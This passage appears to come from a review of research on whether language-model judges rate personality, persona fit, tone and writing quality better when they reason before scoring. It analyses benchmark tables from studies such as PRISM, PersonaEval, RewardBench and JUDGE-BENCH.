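The direct judge gave the rare type to many people who didn't have it. The step-by-step judge mostly stopped doing this, but it also stopped recognising nearly everyone who had the type. The change is largely a shift in scores toward the common type, which happened to match how common the types are on this forum. On the thinking–feeling dimension the gain was smaller, from 68.0% to 72.5%, or nine people.

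Kaggle's users also discuss their own types and use abbreviations for them, so a judge can sometimes find the answer stated in the text, and step-by-step analysis might well help it do so. On *Essays*, where writers don't mention their types, the same prompt did slightly worse than direct rating. But Yang and colleagues found that it often led to useless replies, such as one asking what the user would like to start with, so this comparison isn't a fair test of reasoning either.

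### Adding cues to the prompt

Di Cursi and colleagues tested the effect of adding psychological content to a prompt without any intermediate reasoning steps. In the simple prompt, they asked whether a text expresses a trait and allowed only 1 for yes or 0 for no. The enriched prompt added a description of the trait, a list of typical characteristics, and adjectives that go with each answer. They tried the simple prompt on five models and the enriched one on all but GPT-4, using *Essays*, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, for a total of 135 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and trait.

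The enriched prompt generally made the models much better at following the instructions. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, gave unusable answers for 80% to 85% of the essays with the simple prompt and for none with the enriched one. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1, which gave more unusable answers about the Reddit posts with the enriched prompt. For openness, the number rose from 54 to 220.

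Accuracy improved only occasionally. The enriched prompt made the models attribute traits more often, so they recognised more of the people who had a trait but also wrongly attributed it to more of those who didn't. In a few cases this corrected an existing bias. Mistral, an open model that had found agreeableness too rarely in the Facebook updates, reached an F1 of about 0.6 for both answers, the most balanced result in the study. Only 13 of the 135 combinations had an F1 of at least 0.5 for both answers, and seven of those used the enriched prompt.

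The wording may be partly responsible for this shift. Under the printed template, the judge answers 1 if the text reflects the listed characteristics, but there is no matching list for 0, and only the adjectives cover both answers. Anyone looking for signs of a trait in a long text will usually find some, especially if they aren't asked to look for signs of its absence. Many reasoning-first prompts have the same gap. For instance, the prompt in Zhu, Jin and Coifman's study has the judge look for cues that indicate each trait, such as empathy for agreeableness, but doesn't mention coldness.

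Di Cursi and colleagues changed only the cues in the prompt, and this shifted the scores. So if a prompt adds both cues and reasoning, one can't tell which changed the scores.

### Newer judges and readers' impressions

Newer models don't appear to benefit from reasoning first on this task either. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers a user's personality from conversation and compared it with both kinds of prompt. Their reasoning-first prompt has the judge examine a text's topics, language, values, goals and Big Five cues before scoring each trait from 0 to 1. The texts were Reddit posts from the PANDORA dataset and the student essays.

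| Texts | Judge | Average error, direct | Average error, reasoning first | Root-mean-square error, direct | Root-mean-square error, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDORA | GPT-5.4 | 0.268 | 0.270 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| PANDORA | Qwen-3.6-Max | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| PANDORA | OLMo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.304 | 0.333 | 0.370 |
| *Essays* | GPT-5.4 | 0.451 | 0.455 | 0.491 | 0.493 |
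| *Essays* | Qwen-3.6-Max | 0.469 | 0.472 | 0.514 | 0.518 |
| *Essays* | OLMo-3-7B | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.551 |

Reasoning first increased error in all six comparisons, but usually by a trivial amount. A difference of 0.002 here is less than a hundredth of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. The exception was OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, whose error on PANDORA rose by 0.026, or about a tenth of a point.

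GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.6-Max can reason on their own before they answer, which may have made the comparison less clear. The study's version of OLMo follows instructions but has no thinking mode, so it gives the clearest comparison, and its results are the least favourable to reasoning. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning first can amplify weak evidence.

The essay results are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because the judges did so badly. The labels are 0 or 1, so a judge that always answered 0.5 would have an average error and a root-mean-square error of 0.5. Qwen and OLMo had a root-mean-square error above 0.5 under both prompts. This measure penalises large errors more heavily, so their confident mistakes raised it more than their correct answers lowered it.

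In the same study, reasoning first did help judges name the emotion in 564 lines of dialogue, where the labels came from people who had read the text. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 67.6% for GPT-5.4, from 58.2% to 60.6% for Qwen, and from 51.6% to 61.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some emotions are much more common than others in this small sample, and Lin and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps. Still, the result fits the idea that reasoning helps more when the evidence is in the text than when the judge has to guess how someone would fill in a questionnaire.

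Readers' impressions may therefore be a fairer standard for testing reasoning on personality too, and some recent work uses judges this way. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the judge's scores to represent the traits a reader would perceive in a chatbot's replies, and does not claim that they measure its true personality. It cites research by Wright and colleagues in which language models matched human judgments of personality at least as well as people who knew the person did.

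However, agreement with readers depends heavily on the trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes human ratings of 300 texts written by language models. Correlations between the average human rating and the average of several judges ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. The texts were chosen to cover a wide range of scores, so agreement on ordinary replies is probably lower. These correlations don't separate judges that reasoned from judges that didn't. Written reasons seem to have the most room to improve agreement on deference, unless noise in the human ratings limits how high the correlation can be.

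## Does it help in telling whether a reply fits an assigned persona?

When a model judges whether a reply fits an assigned persona, its prompt includes a description of the character along with the conversation and the reply. A model that infers someone's questionnaire answers from an interview may fail because the interview doesn't reveal them. If written reasons improve ratings of personality, the benefit should therefore be easier to see in judgments of persona fidelity.

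Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing six general-purpose judges with a plain scoring prompt and a reasoning prompt. Neither prompt was consistently better, but the reasoning prompt left the judges no room to write their reasons. Li and colleagues' own method, PRISM, also works without written reasons. It beat both prompts on most measures, though part of its lead comes from how one metric treats ties.

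### Three sets of mismatched replies

The judges scored each case separately, from 1 (very inconsistent with the character) to 5 (very consistent). The cases came in groups, each with one in-character case and one to three out-of-character cases.

In the easy set, the only mismatch pairs the same reply with the opposite profile. The hard set has two mismatches per group. One keeps the reply and switches the profile to another trait, as with the grateful reply described earlier. The other keeps the profile and substitutes a reply written for another trait in the same scene. For a highly agreeable character, the in-character reply thanks a friend for their selflessness and kindness. The substitute, written for an extravert, also thanks the friend and proposes dinner and drinks to celebrate, so a reader could easily accept both.

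The third set, Social-Persona, comes from a multiple-choice test of role-playing and has more detailed characters. One is Pinocchio, whose profile describes him as innocent, naive and adventurous. A user tells him they saw only a deer and some birds, and the judge scores four possible replies. In the correct reply he finds magic in ordinary animals, while in one of the wrong ones he calls watching wildlife a serene experience.

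Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 groups from each of the first two sets. Social-Persona has about 740.

They report AUC, which compares in-character and out-of-character cases across the whole set, and two measures that compare cases only within a group:

Pair-AUC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / all pairs

Strict group accuracy = groups in which the in-character case beats every other case / all groups

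If the in-character case gets a 4 and its three rivals get 4, 3 and 2, the judge's pair-AUC is 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. Strict group accuracy counts the whole group as a failure because of the tie.

Ties therefore matter a lot for a judge that can give only whole numbers from 1 to 5. A judge that gave every case the same score would have a Pair-AUC of 50% and a strict group accuracy of 0%. A judge that gave random decimals would also have a Pair-AUC of 50%, but its strict group accuracy would be 50% on the easy set, 33% on the hard set and 25% on Social-Persona, because one case in each group would always score highest.

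### Results for the two prompts

The table gives strict group accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Easy: direct | Easy: reasoning prompt | Hard: direct | Hard: reasoning prompt | Social-Persona: direct | Social-Persona: reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 77.8 | 72.0 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 3.9 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 20.9 |
| Mistral | 50.6 | 57.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 52.2 | 59.3 |
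| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 26.8 | 28.8 | 60.9 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 44.6 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 93.9 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 69.8 | 72.8 |

The reasoning prompt raised strict group accuracy in nine of the 18 comparisons, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in two. The average gain was 0.9 points, or 0.1 points without Llama's result on the hard set.

Across the three strongest judges (DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 and Gemini), strict group accuracy rose four times and fell four times with the reasoning prompt. Li and colleagues write that the prompt often helps stronger judges, and this is true of GPT-5.4, which never did worse with it.

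Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. With two separate samples of 1,000 groups, the difference would have a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The real error is smaller because both prompts were tested on the same groups, but a gain of 2.0 points for GPT-5.4 on the hard set is still weak evidence. Gemini seems to have scored fewer groups than the open models. Its unrounded results on the easy set, 94.89% and 93.87%, are impossible with 1,000 groups, where every percentage is a multiple of 0.1.

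A few changes are too large to be due to chance. Qwen lost 8.1 points on the hard set and DeepSeek lost 8.4 on Social-Persona. Pair-AUC also fell, from 71.7% to 68.8% for Qwen and from 89.7% to 87.4% for DeepSeek, so the longer prompt made both judges worse at telling the cases apart.

Llama's gain on the hard set, from 3.9% to 18.1%, is the largest, but both figures are below the 33% expected from random decimal scores. Its Pair-AUC rose only from 58.3% to 60.5%. Llama apparently gave most cases in a group the same score under the plain prompt and varied its scores more under the reasoning prompt. This broke many ties but barely improved its ability to recognise the character.

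All six judges have room to improve on the hard set. The three graduate students had a Pair-AUC of 90.5% on it, compared with 79.1% for GPT-5.4 under the reasoning prompt.

### A reasoning prompt that allows only a number

The reasoning prompt lists three things to consider (the reply's aims, its attitude towards the other person and its wording) but requires the answer to be a single integer in a strict format. For a judge that doesn't reason on its own, it is therefore only a longer direct-rating prompt.

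Some of the judges might have reasoned anyway. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash can both reason before they answer, and Li and colleagues don't report whether they did. GPT-5.4 almost certainly didn't, because it ran at temperature 0, meaning it always picked the most likely next piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default. For that reasoning setting, the guide recommends asking the model to think or outline its steps before answering, but the strict format rules that out.

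This helps explain why GPT-5.4's results on the easy set are identical under both prompts, to two decimal places on all three metrics. The judge never scored the wrong profile higher on that set, and only 3% of the groups were ties. With no reasoning and no randomness, both prompts could plausibly have produced the same score for almost every case.

Llama's results on the easy set are also identical under both prompts, which is much harder to explain. Llama ranked only 55% of the groups correctly, so the longer prompt could easily have changed its results, as it did on the other two sets. The main table may list the reasoning prompt's results twice because of a copying error. Li and colleagues report the direct-rating results again in a separate test, where Llama's Pair-AUC on the easy set is 74% and its strict group accuracy is 52%, instead of 71% and 55%. The other direct ratings in that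 test are all within two points of the main results. If the table does contain this error, the reasoning prompt lowered Llama's Pair-AUC by three points and raised its strict group accuracy by three.

### How PRISM works

PRISM has the same three dimensions as the reasoning prompt, but it never asks the judge for a score. It works in four steps:

1. For each dimension, PRISM supplies three labels that describe possible replies. For the attitude of a highly agreeable character, A is warm, accommodating and keen on harmony, B is mixed, flat or generic, and C is blunt or hard-edged.
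2. The judge reads the conversation, the reply and the labels, which appear in random order so that a preference for the first option cannot favour A.
3. PRISM reads off how strongly the judge leans towards each label and converts this into probabilities that add up to 1. If s is the judge's log-score for a label, then q(A) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)).
4. The final score is the average of q(A) over the three dimensions.

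Suppose the judge's log-scores for the attitude labels are −0.4 for A, −1.6 for B and −3.0 for C. Then q(A) for attitude is 0.73. If q(A) is 0.60 for the reply's aims and 0.68 for its wording, the reply's score is the average, (0.60 + 0.73 + 0.68) / 3 = 0.67.

Like the probability-weighted score, this score uses the judge's probabilities, not only its first choice, so two replies almost never tie. It ignores the difference between B and C, so a bland reply and one that contradicts the character get the same low score if the judge gives A the same probability for both.

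Li and colleagues ran PRISM only on the three open judges because it needs access to the judge's probabilities. It had higher strict group accuracy than both prompts on every set. On the hard set, it reached 68.2% with Qwen, 60.3% with Llama and 54.9% with Mistral.

### How much of PRISM's lead comes from ties

On the easy set, each group has only one pair, so one can work out exactly how often a judge tied. A tie adds half a point to Pair-AUC and nothing to strict group accuracy, which means that

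share of ties = 2 × (Pair-AUC − strict group accuracy)

The judge ranked the remaining groups the wrong way round. The table leaves out Llama because its results are in doubt.

| Judge and method | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, direct | 77.8% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5, reasoning prompt | 72.0% | 20.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral, direct | 50.6% | 27.1% | 22.3% |
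| Mistral, reasoning prompt | 57.6% | 16.3% | 26.1% |
| Mistral, PRISM | 85.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

In 16% of groups, Qwen rated the same reply as equally consistent with a character and with that character's opposite.

With the reasoning prompt, Mistral, one of the two open judges, tied less often and got more groups right, but also more wrong. Qwen, the other, tied more often and got more groups wrong.

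If ties count as half right, PRISM's lead over direct rating on the easy set shrinks from 19.8 to 11.8 points for Qwen and from 35.3 to 21.8 for Mistral, so ties account for about 40% of the lead. The rest is a real improvement, since PRISM also more than halved Qwen's outright errors and cut Mistral's by over a third.

The groups in the other two sets have several mismatches each, so one can't calculate the ties exactly, but the lead shrinks much more between the two metrics. On the hard set, PRISM is ahead of direct rating by the following margins:

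| Judge | Lead in strict group accuracy | Lead in Pair-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 31.7 points | 9.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 56.4 points | 17.6 points |
| Mistral | 34.9 points | 14.2 points |

Ties account for only part of the shrinkage. Differences in strict group accuracy are also larger because ranking one case above two rivals is harder than ranking it above one.

Tied scores also affect the comparison with stronger judges. Li and colleagues report that Qwen with PRISM reached 68.2% on the hard set, while GPT-5.4 with the reasoning prompt reached 46.6%. Qwen leads by 80.9% to 79.1% in Pair-AUC, and GPT-5.4 leads by 78.6% to 76.0% in AUC. Roughly matching GPT-5.4 with an older open model is still a good result for PRISM, but the 22-point gap comes mostly from frequent ties between whole-number scores.

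PRISM's advantage is smallest when a judge compares replies across different characters. On Social-Persona, Qwen's AUC was 84.2% with both PRISM and the reasoning prompt, while Mistral's was 78.9% with PRISM and 83.9% with the reasoning prompt. This doesn't matter when choosing the best of several replies for one character, but it does matter for a filter that blocks every reply below a fixed score, because a 0.6 for Pinocchio may not mean the same as a 0.6 for a villain.

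PRISM differs from direct rating in at least three ways. It describes what in-character and out-of-character replies look like, it uses probabilities instead of whole numbers, and it splits the judgment into three parts. Applying the probability-weighted score to the plain prompt would help separate the effects of these changes, because it would remove nearly all ties without changing anything else. Li and colleagues don't report this test, though they had the access needed to run it on the three open judges.

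Tests of each dimension on its own suggest that the split into three parts contributes least. With Qwen on the hard set, Pair-AUC was between 77% and 79% for a single dimension, 81% for all three and 72% for direct rating. With Mistral on Social-Persona, wording alone reached 92%, compared with 87% for all three dimensions.

The dimension scores can also help explain a rating, since a low score for wording suggests that the wording is wrong for the character. To check this, Li and colleagues had three people mark which dimensions each of 450 replies violated. In 63% to 75% of cases, depending on the set, PRISM's lowest-scoring dimension with Llama as the judge was one that people had marked. Picking at random would be right at least a third of the time, and more often when a reply violates several dimensions.

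Something like PRISM could probably also run on GPT-5.4, a closed model, because OpenAI lists token probabilities among the features it supports when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-5.4 doesn't provide them at any other reasoning setting, so anyone using it as a judge has to choose between its probabilities and its trained reasoning.

### Pairs that people compared

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgments as labels, whereas Li and colleagues' labels come from how the groups were built. Each pair in its benchmark contains two replies to the same role-playing conversation. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language technology compared them, and a pair stayed in the benchmark only if one reply was better in some respect and no worse in any other. One of the benchmark's seven parts tests role consistency, meaning whether a reply keeps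 to the character's persona and tone.

| Judge | Accuracy on role consistency |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.9% |
| RoleRM | 80.3% |

GPT-5 reasons before it answers by default and GPT-4o has no thinking mode, yet GPT-4o did slightly better at judging persona fit. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 71 pairs, which would give each a standard error of more than five points, so this part of the benchmark could easily miss a moderate benefit from reasoning. GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4o on following instructions in character (82% against 71%) but behind it on how engaging the replies were (62.5% against 67.7%), though these parts of the benchmark are about as small.

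RoleRM is a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to output a single number for a reply. It writes no reasons and is much smaller than the commercial judges, but it did better than all of them on role consistency. A general-purpose reward model that also writes no reasons scored 70.4%, only a little above GPT-4o. RoleRM differs in that it was trained on people's rankings of role-playing replies, by criteria like those in the test. Some of its lead probably comes from learning these annotators' taste, which other readers might not share.

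### Naming the speaker

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit from reasoning on a related task, in which the judge must identify the speaker. The judge reads a line from a named character, a reply from an unnamed one, and the profiles of four candidates. It then gives each candidate a probability, and it is right if the true speaker gets the highest one. The wrong candidates have profiles that closely resemble the true speaker's.

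Most of the 28,565 dialogues come from English novels, and 1,658 come from Chinese screenplays. The remaining 699 come from a video series in which experts explain a topic to people at five levels, from a child to a fellow expert. For these, the judge has to identify the level.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Models trained to reason did better than closely related models without that training:

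| Model trained to reason | Accuracy | Related model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 38.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.0% | Qwen2.5-32B | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41.4% | Qwen2.5-32B | 37.7% |

Zhou and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently did better than others, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, reached only 41.7%, while GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, reached 58.2%. The kind of training also seems to matter. QwQ, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, gained 16 points over Qwen2.5, while the distilled model, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, gained only four.

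The prompt tells every model in these comparisons to analyse the dialogue step by step before giving the probabilities, so none of the comparisons includes a direct rating. The results show that trained reasoning can improve on prompted reasoning alone, but they don't show how well a judge would do without reasoning.

Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy on the novels from 43.3% to 54.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 35.9% to 46.3% for Qwen-max, a large model from Alibaba. Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model made almost no difference, so most of the errors are not random.

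### A filter that favours a different kind of judge

The choice of dialogues probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues started with over 110,000 dialogues and wanted to remove trivial ones, such as those that mention the speaker's name. They dropped very short replies and then every dialogue for which Qwen-max, which is not a reasoning model, put more than 50% of its probability on the right speaker.

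Suppose two judges each get 800 of 1,000 dialogues right and make their mistakes independently. If a researcher keeps only the 200 dialogues that the first judge got wrong, the first judge scores 0% and the second scores 80%. The real filter is milder, because Qwen-max can be unsure and still favour the right speaker, but it works in the same direction. It lowers scores only for models that make the same mistakes as Qwen-max.

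Qwen-max finished second to last, with 36.1%, just below Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ belongs to the same family, but its long reasoning probably leads it to different mistakes, so some of its 16-point advantage may come from the filter. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the benchmark as a collection of hard cases for Qwen models and models of similar ability. The filter is less likely to explain the whole 27-point gap between DeepSeek's two models, since neither helped to select the dialogues.

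The filter also concentrates any errors in the labels, because a good judge gives a wrong label a low probability. If 1% of the original dialogues had the wrong speaker marked as correct, up to 1,100 of these could pass the filter and make up about 4% of the final set. The printed examples include at least one such error. A scene from *A Storm of Swords* has Tywin Lannister labeled as the speaker, but the accompanying analysis correctly explains why it must be his son Tyrion.

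### What the human score shows

Twenty students, half of them doctoral students, were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Gemini. The students answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence, while the models answered the full set. Zhou and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the comparison is conservative, since people would probably do even better on an ordinary sample. The result also suggests that few dialogues are mislabelled, because mislabelled ones would be especially common among a strong model's confident errors.

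The sample is narrow, though. The students were right 93% of the time on the 45 questions from novels, 60% on the three from screenplays, and 87.5% on the two from the video series.

Zhou and colleagues see identifying the speaker as a minimum requirement, since a judge that can't do this can't credibly judge how well someone plays the role. But a judge of persona fidelity is normally told who the speaker is supposed to be. It has to decide whether the reply sounds like that character, and the benchmark's examples often don't test this.

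In one example, a character recalls what "Mr. Weasley" said at the World Cup. The speaker is Harry Potter, since Ron Weasley would have said "Dad", but Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked Ron because he was there and would naturally quote his father. In another, the first speaker had just been wondering why Ron didn't understand, which shows that he was talking to Ron. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed the reply to Hermione Granger because it was cautious and measured, which is reasonable as a judgment of tone.

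Both questions have a correct answer that a reader can deduce from clues in the text. Step-by-step reasoning is well suited to such deduction, so a gain here is only weak evidence that reasoning would help a judge rate how well a reply suits a character.

People also seem to depend on such clues. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of chatbots that play film characters, uses a language model to judge which of three similar biographies matches a speaker's lines, because earlier studies found that people did worse than automatic methods on such tasks. The students' 90.8% may therefore reflect how well they follow a plot more than how well they recognize a character's voice.

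## Does it help in rating tone, style and writing quality?

Rating how a text sounds usually has no right answer, unlike deducing who is speaking. Studies of other text qualities cover the range between these tasks, from whether an answer is correct to whether a story is moving. Few isolate tone. Most either include it in a broader attribute, such as how engaging a reply is, or treat it as a distraction the judge should ignore. Reasoning helps most clearly when a careful reader could check the answer, and there is little sign that it helps with matters of taste.

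### Answers that a reader can check

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for reasoning in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested three small Qwen 3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench. Each item in this benchmark is a request with two answers, one of them labeled as better, and the judge has to pick that one, so guessing scores 50%. They gave the models the same prompt with thinking mode on and off, and showed them each pair in both orders.

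The benchmark has four parts. Chat contains replies to ordinary requests. In Chat Hard, the two answers are closer, and the worse one often looks better on the surface. Safety tests whether the judge prefers proper refusals of harmful requests and real help with harmless ones. Reasoning contains maths and programming problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. The rubric in the last column is a short list of criteria for that kind of request.

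| Part | 1.7B, thinking off | 1.7B, thinking on | 4B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 4B, thinking off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Chat Hard | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Reasoning | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Thinking mode gave the 4B model about 19 more points on both Chat Hard and Reasoning. It added only one point on Chat, where the model was already right 95% of the time. The smallest model, at 0.6B, also gained 19 points on Reasoning but stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety. A judge apparently needs some baseline ability before reasoning can help with harder comparisons.

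None of these tasks involves rating tone. In Chat Hard, style matters mostly because the judge has to look past it. Jayarao and colleagues tested this more directly by having another model pad the worse answers with extra words. The 4B model's verdicts stayed consistent 83.5% of the time with thinking mode on and 73.9% with it off. A judge that reasons is therefore less likely to mistake length for quality. This doesn't show that it would be better at rating how wordy or warm a reply is, because those ratings measure the surface features themselves.

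Safety is the exception, and probably the part most like tone. Thinking mode raised the 4B model's accuracy on safety by 3.5 points, while the rubric raised it by 11. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety depends on a policy, and the rubric states that policy, including what a good refusal looks like. The rubric did not help the smallest model, whose accuracy fell by four points. The right tone for a company's chatbot is also partly a convention. A judge can't work out a convention by thinking harder, so telling it the criteria may help more than letting it reason.

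Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the opposite experiment by removing the reasons. In their test suite, SAGE, the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and it is inconsistent if it doesn't favour the same answer both times. The 650 questions cover factual accuracy, instruction following, maths, safety and staying on topic. Each question has six answers, which makes 15 pairs. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so they are similar in quality.

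The judges normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the prompt allowed only the verdict, most of them became less consistent on the easy set. The effect on the hard set depended on the judge. Qwen3-30B did 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Giving reasons therefore helped more reliably on the easier comparisons. One possible explanation is that a judge that looks for the difference in a clear-cut pair will find the same one in either order, whereas with two equally good answers it can write a plausible argument for whichever it favours.

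Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. The more consistent of Feng, Wang and colleagues' 13 judges tended to make fewer errors on two benchmarks with labels (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89), but that compares different models. It doesn't show that making one model more consistent with a prompt also makes it more accurate. On SAGE's hard set, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, on 39.6% of pairs compared with 46.7%. But when researchers asked slightly different versions of these models to rate summaries, R1's ratings agreed with people's less than V3's did on most qualities.

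### Summaries and translations

Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, compared five reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training. The judges rated machine-written summaries of 100 news articles on four attributes that people had also rated from 1 to 5:

- consistency, or whether the summary's facts match the article
- relevance, or whether it picks out the important points
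- coherence, or whether it hangs together
- fluency, or whether the sentences read well

A reader can check consistency against the article. Fluency is the closest of the four to style, though it concerns well-formed sentences more than manner of writing.

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters order the texts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the reasoning model's tau minus the other model's, so a positive number favours reasoning.

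| Reasoning model and its counterpart | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | +0.234 | −0.143 | −0.081 | −0.199 |
| R1-Distill Llama 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.065 | −0.115 | −0.107 | +0.046 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B, Qwen2.5 32B | +0.091 | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.067 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.236 | +0.027 | +0.054 |
| o3-mini (high effort), GPT-4o mini | −0.188 | −0.059 | +0.161 | +0.048 |

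The largest gain was DeepSeek-R1's on consistency, where tau rose from 0.331 to 0.565. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a judge compare claims with a source, but three of the five reasoning models did worse on consistency, so reasoning doesn't always help even on an attribute that can be checked. On fluency, three models improved slightly and two did worse, with the larger loss cutting DeepSeek-R1's tau by more than half. All five reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on relevance and on the average of the four attributes.

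Larionov and colleagues also used a second set of summaries whose human scores had not been published online, so the models could not have seen those scores in training. Four of the five reasoning models did worse on this set as well. The exception was o3-mini, which scored 0.644 to GPT-4o mini's 0.634.

The results for translation were similar, except that o3-mini improved as its reasoning effort increased. The judges had to list the errors in a translation and say how serious each one was, and the measure was the correlation with human scores for three language pairs. The reasoning models did better in only three of 15 comparisons, but two of the three were clear wins for o3-mini. On English–German translations, its correlation was 0.471 at low effort, 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high. On the summaries, its average was practically the same at all three settings. Longer reasoning can turn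 up more errors in a translation, but a rating of how well a summary reads may depend more on an overall impression, which extra reasoning doesn't improve.

The prompt asked every judge for explanations as well as scores, so, as in *PersonaEval*, none of the summary comparisons includes a purely direct rating. Reasoning training also changes a model in other ways. The two DeepSeek models are a fairly close match because they share a base model, but o3-mini and GPT-4o mini may differ in much besides reasoning.

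### Engaging replies and moving stories

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of attributes. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, contains 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, from grammar and toxicity to the quality of recipes and chatbot replies. In the main experiment, 11 models had to pick an answer without explaining it. The researchers also tried step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and reworded prompts, but none of them led to systematic improvements. A few attributes may have benefited, but this overall result rules out a large gain across all of them.

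The breakdown by attribute comes from the prompts without explanations, so it shows where explanations would have room to improve the ratings. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity and on whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. All the models did poorly at rating how engaging a text is, the listed attribute closest to tone.

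For the two sets of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.22 and 0.26, while a single human rater's scores correlated with the combined human ratings at 0.61 and 0.56. Noise in the human ratings therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for GPT-4o's low correlations. Language-model judges also agreed with people less about machine-written text than about human-written text, which is a problem for using them to rate a chatbot's manner.

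The most direct comparison on matters of taste is a small part of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). To choose a judge for short stories, the researchers tested several on 80% of a set of 97 stories. Five people had rated the stories from 1 to 5 on authenticity, empathy, engagement, how strongly they provoke emotion, and narrative complexity. One judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was tested both with and without reasoning first, with the same number of rated examples each time, and it has no thinking mode that could confound the comparison. The table gives its rank correlations with the average human rating. The last column gives the highest correlation that the reliability of the five raters' average allows.

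| Attribute | Direct rating | Reasoning first | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion provocation | 0.702 | 0.627 | 0.79 |
| Empathy | 0.671 | 0.658 | 0.83 |
| Authenticity | 0.561 | 0.499 | 0.66 |
| Engagement | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.79 |
| Narrative complexity | 0.568 | 0.664 | 0.77 |

Reasoning first lowered the correlation for four of the five attributes and raised it for narrative complexity. The average fell from 0.578 to 0.561. With about 78 stories, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so no single change is strong evidence. The pattern is still plausible, because a judge can list the features that make a story complex, such as subplots or conflicting motives, but such a list is a poor guide to whether the story moves anyone. The engagement result is the most disappointing, because the direct rating reached only half the ceiling and reasoning first did not improve it.

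The researchers then ran the same judges on 60 pairs of newer stories. Llama gave both stories the same authenticity score in 52 pairs when it reasoned first, and in 17 when it rated directly. On the other four attributes, reasoning first produced fewer ties (24 out of 240, against 36 with direct rating). So reasoning doesn't always make a judge's scores more alike, but it left Llama almost unable to tell two stories apart on authenticity.

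### Sarcasm and moral verdicts

Sarcasm is closer to tone than anything in these datasets, and people often disagree about it. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a competition that includes this disagreement in what models must predict. For one dataset, four or six people had rated each reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, and the model had to predict how their ratings were distributed. In another, between two and 21 people had marked replies from Twitter and Reddit as ironic or not.

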